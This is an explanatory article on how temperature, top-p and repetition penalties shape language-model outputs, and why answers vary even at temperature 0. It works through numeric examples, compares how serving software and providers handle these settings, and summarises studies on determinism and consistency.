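# How temperature, top-p and frequency penalties affect the consistency, format and accuracy of language-model answers

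## How the settings change the choice of each word

A large language model writes an answer one small piece of text at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure, called decoding, picks one. Temperature, top-p and the repetition penalties are decoding settings. They change how the software gets from the model's scores to a word, but not what the model has learned. The 2025 paper *LZ Penalty* describes a sampler with a temperature, a top-p and a frequency or repetition penalty as "industry-standard". People who build question-answering systems adjust these settings to try to get the same answer every time, keep to a format, stop repetition or reduce invented facts.

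The small pieces are tokens. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a page of the company's developer documentation, gives a rule of thumb of four characters or three-quarters of a word per token in English, and shows the sentence "ChatGPT is great!" as six tokens. Once the decoding procedure has picked a token, the software appends it to the text, and the model scores every possible next token again with the longer text as its input. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

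$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

One different token near the beginning can change everything after it, and the small chance of picking a different token at each step adds up. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at each of 100 steps, random sampling will pick it every time in only about 37% of runs.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

For each candidate token *i* the model produces a logit, $z_i$, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. Temperature, *T*, divides every logit beforehand:

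$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}$$

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the choice of settings with the question "What is the capital of Australia?" A well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability, but Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and other cities get some too. For simplicity, suppose there are only four candidates, each a single token, with logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0. At *T* = 1, the exponentials of the logits are 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1. They add up to 31.2, so Canberra's probability is 20.1/31.2, or 0.64.

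| Token | Logit | Probability at *T* = 0.5 | at *T* = 1 | at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Perth | 0 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The odds between two tokens depend only on the gap between their logits, divided by *T*. A gap of one point gives odds of 2.7 to 1 at *T* = 1, 7.4 to 1 at *T* = 0.5 and 1.6 to 1 at *T* = 2. Temperature never changes the ranking, so Canberra comes first in every column. At a very high temperature, the probability of each of the four cities approaches one in four.

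Sampling at *T* = 1 would name the wrong city in more than a third of runs, even though the model ranks the right one first. Greedy decoding avoids this by always taking the most probable token. The formula approaches greedy decoding as *T* approaches 0. At exactly 0 it would divide by zero, so software switches to greedy decoding instead. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, does so for any temperature below 0.00001.

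### Top-p and the unreliable tail

Always choosing the most likely token works well when the answer is a capital city, but it tends to go wrong in longer text. Researchers developed top-p while studying this problem. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable, soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university. Pure sampling, which draws from the model's full distribution at *T* = 1, produced incoherent sentences about "Bolivian Cavalleros".

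"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" traces the incoherence of randomly sampled text to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that each have a very low probability but together receive more than they should. If the tail held, say, 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token answer would have an 87% chance of including at least one token from it, and the model would then have to continue from that token.

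Lowering the temperature shrinks the tail, but Holtzman and colleagues found that it also reduced variety and brought back repetition. Another method of the time, top-k sampling, keeps a fixed number of the likeliest tokens, *k*. A fixed number is too large where only one continuation makes sense and too small where hundreds do. Their own proposal was nucleus sampling, which most software now labels top-p. It keeps the smallest set of tokens, $V^{(p)}$, whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the rest, and rescales what remains:

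$$P'(x)=\frac{P(x)}{\sum_{y\in V^{(p)}}P(y)}\ \text{ if } x\in V^{(p)},\qquad P'(x)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

In the Australian example with *p* = 0.9 and *T* = 1, Canberra and Sydney together reach only 0.88, so top-p also keeps Melbourne, which brings the total to 0.97, and drops Perth. Dividing by 0.97 gives Canberra 0.67, Sydney 0.24 and Melbourne 0.09. At *T* = 0.5, Canberra and Sydney already reach 0.98, so top-p keeps only those two, with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. At *T* = 2, Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne reach only 0.898, so Perth stays in too and top-p removes nothing. Whenever one token has a probability of at least 0.9, top-p keeps only that token, and that step is the same as greedy decoding.

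The original evidence for top-p concerns open-ended writing. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web document, and compared them with human text. They noted that repetition and blandness are less of a problem where the input closely determines the output, as in translation, so their results do not carry over directly to short factual answers. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved, in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in real language. This guarantee rules out gibberish, but not a wrong answer such as Sydney, which people sometimes give to this question.

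### The three penalties

Top-p does not stop loops, because it removes only unlikely tokens and the tokens in a loop are likely. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rises with each repetition, so a loop strengthens itself. Penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared, so they can act on the likely tokens that top-p keeps.

OpenAI publishes one formula for two of them. If $c_i$ is the number of times token *i* has already appeared, then

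$$z_i'=z_i-c_i\,\alpha_{\text{frequency}}-[c_i>0]\,\alpha_{\text{presence}}$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the token has appeared at all and 0 if it has not. The frequency penalty grows with every use. The presence penalty applies once and stays the same.

Suppose an answer has already used Canberra three times and the other cities not at all. A frequency penalty of 0.5 lowers Canberra's logit from 3 to 1.5, below Sydney's 2. At *T* = 1, Sydney then has a probability of 0.47 and Canberra 0.29. A presence penalty of 0.5 would lower Canberra's logit only to 2.5, still above Sydney's. A frequency penalty of 1 would bring Canberra level with Sydney after a single use. The formula lowers a repeated token's logit whether the token is padding or the answer to the question. OpenAI suggests values of about 0.1 to 1 for a modest reduction in repetition and up to 2 for strong suppression, but warns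 that strong suppression can noticeably degrade the text.

The repetition penalty is older, and it multiplies or divides where OpenAI's penalties subtract. Keskar and colleagues wanted the accuracy of greedy decoding without its loops, so they divided the logit of every token already generated by a constant, $\theta$:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp\big(z_i/(T\,I_i)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(z_j/(T\,I_j)\big)},\qquad I_i=\theta\ \text{if token } i \text{ has appeared, otherwise } 1$$

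They found that a $\theta$ of about 1.2 gave a good balance between truthful text and lack of repetition, provided the model had learned a reliable enough distribution. A $\theta$ of 1 switches the penalty off. With a $\theta$ of 1.2, Canberra's logit falls from 3 to 2.5 whether the answer has used the word once or ten times.

The size of the reduction depends on the logit. Canberra loses 0.5, Melbourne would lose 0.17, and Perth, at 0, would lose nothing. A negative logit would rise, since −3 divided by 1.2 is −2.5. Later software fixes this flaw by multiplying negative logits by the penalty. The Chinese-language blog post *repetition_penality的作用与实现* (2025) quotes the relevant lines from Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library for running models. The code comments in the Docs.rs copy of llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, mention the same "negative logit fix".

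Even with this repair, the effect of a repetition penalty depends on where the logits' zero point lies. Adding 10 to all four logits would not change any probability in the table, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But a repetition penalty of 1.2 would then lower Canberra from 13 to 10.8, behind Sydney at 12 and Melbourne at 11. The same penalty value can therefore be mild for one model and severe for another. The frequency and presence penalties do not have this problem, because subtracting 0.5 has the same effect wherever the zero point lies.

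### The order of operations

Software usually applies the penalties first, then temperature, then top-p. vLLM follows this order, according to its documentation, and makes the greedy choice straight after the penalties, so penalties still have an effect at temperature 0. With a frequency penalty of 0.5, Canberra scores higher than Sydney after Canberra has been used once, ties with it after two uses, and scores lower after three, when greedy decoding switches to Sydney. Top-p has no effect at temperature 0 because only one token can be chosen, and vLLM resets it to 1.

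A fixed penalty also has a larger effect at a low temperature, because it is subtracted from the logit before the division by *T*. Subtracting 1.5 from Canberra's logit cuts its odds against each of the other cities by a factor of 2.1 at *T* = 2, 4.5 at *T* = 1 and 20 at *T* = 0.5. Someone who chooses a penalty at *T* = 1 and later lowers the temperature to make answers more consistent therefore also strengthens the effect of the same penalty.

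llama.cpp departs from the usual order. The manual page for Debian's *llama-server*, a package of the program's server, gives a default sequence that starts with the penalties and ends with temperature, after top-p. Top-p then works on the probabilities at *T* = 1, and a value of 0.9 keeps Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne whatever the temperature. At *T* = 0.5 Melbourne retains a chance of about 1.6%, where vLLM would have removed it; at *T* = 2 Perth is gone, where vLLM would have left it at 10%.

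Default settings also differ. If a request doesn't set temperature or top-p, llama.cpp uses 0.8 and 0.95 respectively, while vLLM uses 1 for both unless the model's own configuration overrides them. Modular, which makes software for running models, warns in its guide *LLM inference parameters* that settings with the same name can behave differently across models and frameworks.

### Whether the penalties count the prompt

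In a question-answering system, the prompt holds the question, the instructions and often the source documents. A penalty that counts the prompt lowers the logits of the names and terms that the answer needs before the model has written a word. Keskar and colleagues counted only generated tokens, but some later software also counts the prompt. The table below compares OpenAI, vLLM, Hugging Face, SGLang (another open-source serving program), Google Cloud and OpenRouter (a service that passes requests on to many companies' models). The Google Cloud entry comes from *Content generation parameters*, the OpenRouter entry from *Parameters*, and the Transformers entry from Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*. A dash marks a penalty outside the comparison.

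| Documentation | Text that the frequency and presence penalties count | Text that the repetition penalty counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generated text | – |
| Google Cloud | Generated text | – |
| vLLM | Generated text | Prompt and generated text |
| SGLang | Generated text | Generated text |
| Hugging Face | – | Prompt and generated text, with an option to leave out the prompt |
| OpenRouter | "Input" | "Input" |

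OpenRouter's wording conflicts with OpenAI's formula, which counts only tokens the model has already produced. OpenRouter forwards requests, so the rule of the company running the model probably applies. In llama.cpp, penalties are based by default on only the last 64 tokens, and the manual page does not specify whether these can include tokens from the prompt.

Whether a repetition penalty counts the words in the prompt can change what the model writes. In a Hugging Face example, a small model continues the opening "I'm not going to" with a repetition penalty of 1.1. Its second sentence is "I'll just have to go out and play" when the penalty counts the prompt, but begins "I'm going to have to go through a lot of things" when it doesn't.

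### Determinism, consistency and correctness

Determinism, consistency and correctness are easy to confuse when choosing these settings. A system is deterministic if the same input always gives exactly the same text. It is consistent if the same question gets the same answer on repeated runs, even in different words. A system that answers "Canberra" on one run and "The capital is Canberra" on the next is consistent but not deterministic. An answer is correct if it agrees with the facts, or with the source it should rely on.

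In theory, greedy decoding is deterministic, so OpenRouter promises the same response every time at temperature 0. OpenAI promises only "(mostly) deterministic" output, even with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random draw), because the systems that run a model can also change its output.

In the four-city example, lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent, whether or not they are correct. At *T* = 1, two independent runs name the same city 48% of the time. They agree 76% of the time at *T* = 0.5 and always under greedy decoding. The share of correct answers rises from 64% to 86% to 100%. If the model had wrongly learned to give Sydney the logit of 3 and Canberra the 2, the runs would agree just as often, but the share of correct answers would fall from 24% to 12% to zero. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose its top-ranked answer more often, and that ranking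 comes from training and the prompt.

An example in Hugging Face's documentation unintentionally shows that a low temperature can make answers consistent without making them accurate. At a temperature of 0.0001, GPT-2 twice completes "Hugging Face Company is" with "a company that has been around for over 20 years", although the company was founded in 2016.

A false or unsupported statement presented as fact, like that one, is a hallucination. A fabrication is a hallucination in which the model gives a specific answer about something that does not exist or that its source does not contain. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia is a hallucination but not a fabrication, since the question has a true answer. Giving a population figure for an invented town is a fabrication. The model should instead say that the answer is unknown or not in the source, which is called abstention. Decoding treats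 an abstention like any other text. Greedy decoding will produce "I don't know" only if the first token of that phrase is more probable than the first digit of an invented figure. At a higher temperature, either token can be sampled.

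## Checking whether a model accepts the settings

In late 2026, developers can no longer change the decoding settings of many leading commercial models. When a program requests a temperature of 0, the API, the interface through which it sends requests to a model, can apply the setting, reject the request with an error, or accept the request and ignore the setting. The outcome depends on the model, the company that hosts it and sometimes the other settings in the request.

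### What each provider accepts

Anthropic has withdrawn temperature, top-p and top-k from its newest Claude models. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three because some values return an error. The *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* gives the same instruction for a smaller model, and the *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* says the settings return an error on that model too. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them.

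Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud company that also hosts Claude models, publishes the values that two of them allow. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* limits temperature to 1.0 and top-p to at least 0.99 but below 1, and rules out top-k. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* narrows top-p to exactly 0.99 and forbids setting it together with temperature. These values have almost no effect, because a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and a top-p of 0.99 removes at most the least likely 1%. A request that sets temperature to 1.0 can succeed on a model that would reject 0.

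Whether a recent OpenAI model accepts temperature and top-p depends on its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much intermediate thinking it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two never accept a temperature. Terra's default effort is medium, so developers must change it to "none" before setting a temperature. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra also rejects "none", according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory. If the GPT-6 rule still applies, that model doesn't accept a temperature either.

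Some models in the GPT-5 series already had similar limits. A user of the website software Drupal, siva01, reported that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned the error "Unsupported parameter: 'top_p' is not supported with this model." According to a developer's complaint on OpenAI's forum, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature when the request doesn't mention reasoning, but GPT-5.5 does not, because its default reasoning effort is different. The same developer found that more of the reasoning models now accept temperature and top-p with reasoning off, along with frequency and presence penalties that the documentation leaves out.

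Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests that contain temperature, top-p or top-k, but ignore the values. Google applies this change to all later Gemini releases and warns that future generations will return an error instead. Gemini 4 will therefore probably either ignore the settings or reject them.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI fixes some of these settings for its Kimi models, and any other value returns an error. According to its *Model Parameter Reference*, Kimi K2.6 has a fixed temperature, a top-p fixed at 0.95, and frequency and presence penalties fixed at 0. The earlier K2 series let developers change the penalties. Moonshot AI also fixes temperature and top-p for Kimi K3 and applies the K3 constraints to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

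Whether a setting works can depend as much on the host as on the model. NVIDIA also runs Kimi K3 and, according to its *Request response from the model*, accepts any temperature from 0 to 1 but no changes to top-p or the penalties. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's own API returns an error for any non-default value. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the same request succeeds through OpenRouter, but the settings have no effect.

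| Model | Where it runs | Response to a non-default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Returns an error for some values |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | Returns an error |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | Returns an error |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | OpenRouter | Ignores it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | Honours it |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google | Ignores it |
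| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | Does not support it |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Supports it only with reasoning off |
| Kimi K2.6, K3, K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Returns an error |
| Kimi K3 | NVIDIA | Accepts values from 0 to 1 |
| Open-weight models | The user's own machines | Honours it |

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. People who run one themselves, with a program such as vLLM or llama.cpp, can use every setting the program offers. But they may have little evidence about how well the model works at values other than the ones its maker chose. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's page on Hugging Face, reports results only at a temperature of 1.0, so its scores don't show how well the model works at 0.2.

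### How to detect an ignored setting

An ignored setting is harder to notice than one that causes an error, because the request succeeds and the answer looks normal. Suppose a developer sets temperature to 0 for the question about Australia's capital, but the API silently uses 1. With the logits from the earlier example, the system will name Canberra in 64% of runs instead of all of them. The developer may then spend days rewriting the prompt because they believe decoding is already greedy.

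Ignored settings can also spoil an experiment. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores temperature, so someone who compares its answers at temperatures of 0 and 1 is comparing two batches from the same distribution. Any difference between them is due to chance, and the experimenter could easily but wrongly conclude that temperature has no effect on the task.

A setting can also get lost before it reaches the provider. *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions* describes one such risk in TanStack's programming library for calling many companies' models. The library moved temperature and similar options to a new place in its code, partly because reasoning models treat them differently. A program that still passes them the old way may never send them.

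Documentation covers only one part of this chain, so the whole system is worth testing. The test needs a prompt with many acceptable answers, such as "Invent a name for a seaside town. Reply with the name only."

1. Send the prompt 20 times at temperature 0, each time in a new conversation.
2. Send it 20 times at the highest temperature the API accepts, and change nothing else.
3. Count the different names in each batch.

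If the API applies the temperature setting, the first batch should contain one name or very few, and the second should contain more. Garbled text in the second batch is also a sign that the setting works. If the API ignores temperature, the two batches will be about equally varied. The first batch may contain more than one name even when the setting works, because greedy decoding does not always give identical text in practice.

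The prompt has to be open-ended because answers to a factual question may vary too little. If the model gives the same answer 95% of the time at the default temperature, all 20 runs will agree in about 36% of batches even if the API ignores the setting. If no answer has more than a 20% chance, 20 identical answers would occur by chance less than once in a trillion batches. Some models give one answer most of the time even to an open-ended prompt. If both batches contain almost nothing but the same name, the result is inconclusive and the developer needs to try a different prompt. A cache that stores whole answers can also make every run identical, so the developer should switch it off first.

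The same method works for the other settings. For top-p, the two extremes are 0.01, which almost always leaves only the most likely token, and 1, which removes nothing. For the frequency penalty, it is better to have the model write one word 50 times, once with a penalty of 0 and once with 2. If the word is a single token, a penalty of 2 lowers its logit by 20 after ten repetitions. If the penalty is applied, the model should soon stop or switch to other words.

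### Why the makers restrict the settings

Before removing the controls, Google advised developers to keep Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1.0 because lower values may cause looping, which also affected greedy decoding in much older models. It then locked the temperature control for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in AI Studio, its testing website. Manuel_Cojulun asked in *Cant change temperature using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in AI Studio*, a thread on Google's developer forum, whether this was a bug. The reply was that Google intended it and recommended the default for Gemini 3 models. The API still accepted temperature changes for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at the time, but it began to ignore them with Gemini 3.6 Flash.

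The advice contradicts developers' long-standing habit of setting a low temperature for factual questions, which could make answers from these models worse. The warning that low values may cause loops is a reason to avoid them on tasks where loops occur, but it doesn't by itself explain why Google also removed top-p and temperatures above 1.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's migration guides tell developers to remove the settings without explaining why. Developers commonly guess that the companies train their reasoning models with one set of sampling values, and that the models become unreliable when those values change. Another guess involves watermarks, hidden marks that identify text as AI-generated. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for November 2026, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack the company's watermark if the request changes temperature, top-p or top-k. That would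 give Anthropic a motive to keep the settings fixed, but the notes don't present it as the reason.

Some objections are about broken software. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer found "more gotchas than the announcement implied" and listed the new errors for custom sampling values among the changes that break a program when someone changes only the model's name. Others object to losing variety. A developer who sends the same research question to five copies of a model wants five different ideas, and raising the temperature used to be an easy way to encourage them. Some developers now add random variations to the prompt instead.

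The change also removes a diagnostic tool. OpenAI tells developers to stop requesting log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token and its main alternatives, when reasoning is on. Without them, a developer can't see whether Canberra was much more likely than Sydney or only slightly more likely, and has to estimate the difference from repeated runs.

### What the makers offer instead

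The most prominent replacement for these settings is one that controls how much the model thinks. Anthropic calls it effort, OpenAI and Moonshot AI call it reasoning effort, and Google calls it thinking level. Claude Fable 5.2 has five effort levels and defaults to "high", while Kimi K3 has "low", "high" and "max" and defaults to "max".

The effort setting affects how much the model writes before its answer. Unlike temperature, it does not change how the model samples each token, which still depends on values the maker has fixed. More thinking may make the correct answer more likely, but two runs can still reason differently and reach different answers.

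Effort levels also differ between models. Anthropic recalibrated them for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the same level produces a different amount of thinking than on Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to "medium", one level below Fable 5.2's default. Anthropic warns that a developer who moves from Opus to Fable without setting the level will see cost, speed and results change without getting an error. Anyone who needs stable behaviour should set effort explicitly and test it again after changing models.

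Output schemas, which the companies call structured outputs, restrict an answer to a form that software can read. They partly replace prefilling, in which a developer wrote the first words of the answer and the model continued from there. Google says developers used prefilling to force answers into the JSON data format or to prevent introductory remarks. It now rejects prefilled requests, as Anthropic does on its recent models. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic does not offer schemas to organisations that manage their own encryption keys.

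A schema limits which answers are possible but does not determine which one the model gives. If it allows only the four cities in the earlier example, every answer at a temperature of 1 will have the right format, but more than a third will still be wrong.

The makers also suggest writing better instructions. Anthropic recommends prompting in place of the sampling settings, and Google advises developers to "improve determinism" with a system instruction, a standing set of rules that accompanies each request. An instruction changes the logits themselves, so it can change which answer ranks first, which temperature cannot do. If a model ranks Sydney first as Australia's capital, an instruction to distinguish the capital from the largest city might move Canberra to the top.

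Even a good instruction usually leaves some chance of another answer. Suppose it raises Canberra's logit from 3 to 5 and leaves the others unchanged. At a temperature of 1, Canberra's probability rises from 64% to 93%, but the model still names the wrong city in about one run in 14. With greedy decoding, the model would name Canberra every time, even without the instruction.

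## Getting the same answer to the same question

Sending the same question many times at temperature 0 often produces several different texts, even when the model honours the setting. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes a warning from Anthropic's documentation that at temperature 0 "results will not be fully deterministic". Greedy decoding always picks the same token from the same logits, but the logits change slightly from run to run because of the way computers add numbers.

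### From rounding to a different text

A model computes its logits from very long sums. Computers store the numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so they round as they add, and the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 the same way and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

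Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by Horace He, argues that a server would produce exactly the same texts if it received exactly the same requests in exactly the same groups. It disputes the common explanation that answers vary mainly because the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) work at once and the order of additions depends on which core finishes first. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result every time, and the computation of a model's logits usually contains no step in which the finishing order matters.

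A server processes many users' requests together in a batch to use its hardware more efficiently, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a long sum across several cores and then adds the subtotals. Adding in a different order changes the rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can neither see nor control. According to Thinking Machines Lab, servers that use other kinds of processor have the same problem.

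The differences in token probabilities between runs are usually tiny. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran ten exam questions 50 times each, batched with other randomly chosen questions, on four models and four kinds of chip. For about 90% of the leading candidate tokens, the probability varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, but for about 1% it varied by as much as 5 points. Larger batches gave more variation, while the type of chip and the size of the model made little difference.

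Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but that this variation barely changed the probabilities after softmax when one token dominated. With two candidate tokens, a small change *d* in the gap between their logits changes a token's probability, *p*, by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. If *d* is 0.04, a probability of 50% changes by one percentage point and a probability of 99% changes by 0.04 points.

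Under greedy decoding, even a one-point change affects the output only if it changes which token ranks first. In the four-city example, Canberra's logit is one point above Sydney's, so a shift of 0.04 leaves Canberra first. If the lead were only 0.01, the same shift could put Sydney first. Rounding can therefore change the ranking of the tokens, which temperature never does. Once one token differs, the later logits differ by much more than rounding error, and the two answers may never converge again.

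### The Thinking Machines experiment and its fix

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. The model produced 80 distinct answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 answers gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". This split produced only two versions, and the others came from near-ties later in the text. Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Someone who only wanted to know where Feynman was born would therefore have had a consistent answer, even though the system was not deterministic.

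To fix this, the lab made the order of the additions independent of the batch size, a property called batch invariance. It rewrote the kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out each operation, for the three kinds that involve long sums. The hardest was attention, the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens. Standard software divides the earlier tokens into however many parts will keep the cores busy. The new kernel instead fixes the size of each part, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

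The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal settings. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42.

LMSYS adopted the idea for the serving software SGLang later the same month. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode with an average slowdown of 34%. In tests of 50 runs, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar mode as a beta feature and lists several dozen open-weight models on which it has been tested.

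The average slowdown understates how much one deterministic request can slow a shared server. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, but it forced the whole batch through the slower kernels and cut total output by 56%. More recent designs reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast kernels but controls the size of the batches they receive, and produces 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant serving. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the few values through which the batch influences the choice of kernel. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes.

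Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in one piece or several, or reuse work from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. *Vosti* (2026) tested such variations and found mismatched logits in the deterministic modes of both vLLM and SGLang. A mismatch changes a greedy answer only when the top tokens are nearly tied, so these modes should still make differing answers much rarer.

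### Identical text and identical answers

Suppose every token in a 200-token answer has a 0.99 chance of being the same as in the previous run, provided that all the tokens before it were the same. The whole text then repeats with a probability of

$$0.99^{200}\approx 0.13$$

or about 13% of the time. A one-token answer repeats 99% of the time. Even if the chance per token rises to 0.999, the long answer repeats only 82% of the time. Real answers are less even than this, because most tokens are practically certain and a few are near-ties, but a longer answer still has more places where it can split.

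Two runs can produce different texts and still give the same answer. Suppose the 200 tokens explain which city is the capital of Australia, and 95% of the texts that diverge still name the same city. The two runs then agree on the city about 96% of the time (0.13 + 0.87 × 0.95), although their texts match only 13% of the time. Whether the system is reliable enough depends on how its output is used. A reader who wants the name of the city will be satisfied, but a software test that compares whole texts will fail in 87% of runs.

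An early study measured both kinds of agreement. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models. They set temperature to 0 and top-p to 1, fixed the seed, and ran every question ten times. They then counted the questions on which all ten texts were identical, and those on which all ten runs chose the same option. These are the results for GPT-4o when the prompt included a few solved examples:

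| Task | Same option in all 10 runs | Same text in all 10 runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 99.6% | 46.0% | 98.8% |
| Ordering three objects | 99.6% | 36.8% | 100% |
| Spotting a humorous name change | 95.2% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Public relations | 92.7% | 37.3% | 76.4% |
| European history | 81.2% | 9.1% | 81.5% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% | 74.5% |
| Recognising shapes from code | 63.2% | 0% | 68.4% |
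| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0% | 69.0% |

On the humorous-names questions, GPT-4o never produced the same text in all ten runs, but it chose the same option every time on 95% of them. On college mathematics, its choice of option also changed between runs. It answered 88% of those questions correctly at least once in ten runs, but only 44% correctly every time. Across all the models and tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of ten supposedly identical runs.

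Atil and colleagues also found that longer outputs tended to agree less, in the chosen option as well as the text, and suggested limiting answer length. The worked example shows why that could help, though harder questions may also produce both longer answers and more disagreement. When the team ran the smaller Llama 3 model on their own GPUs, without the usual techniques for speeding up a server, its output was deterministic. This fits the explanation Thinking Machines Lab published a year later.

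They say that top-p has "little effect on determinism". Their experiments used temperature 0, where top-p has no effect, so the finding does not carry over to higher temperatures.

### More recent measurements

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones also change their answers. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models an exam of 60 graduate-level economics problems. Each problem came in four versions, and each model answered every version five times at temperature 0. Akimitsu scored consistency as (5 − *a*)/5, where *a* is the number of times the final answer changed over the five runs, so a score of 1 means five identical answers. The average score was between 0.86 and 0.88 for all four versions, which means that the answer changed about 0.6 to 0.7 times in five runs, not that 86% of the answers agreed.

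Rounding explains only part of that. In this set-up, the temperature setting had no effect on some models, including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.5, which went on sampling. In pilot runs, DeepSeek R1 changed its answer on about one problem in five. Akimitsu also sent every request through OpenRouter, which spreads the requests for a model across several companies, some of which run open-weight models at reduced numerical precision. The scores therefore describe what a customer of such a service would experience, but they overstate how much greedy decoding varies on a single, stable server.

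In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of temperature. Each question described a small network of people who trust one another to different degrees, and the model had to work out the range within which one person's trust in another should fall. The researchers ran each question five times at each temperature and calculated an inconsistency rate, the share of questions on which the five outputs were not all identical. Lower temperatures gave lower inconsistency rates, but accuracy showed no clear relationship with temperature. The more accurate models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, were also more consistent.

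An inconsistency rate depends heavily on the number of runs. If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time, two runs will disagree on about 10% of questions. With five runs, at least one will differ on 23% of questions, and with ten runs, at least one will differ on 40%. Rates from different studies are comparable only if the number of runs is the same.

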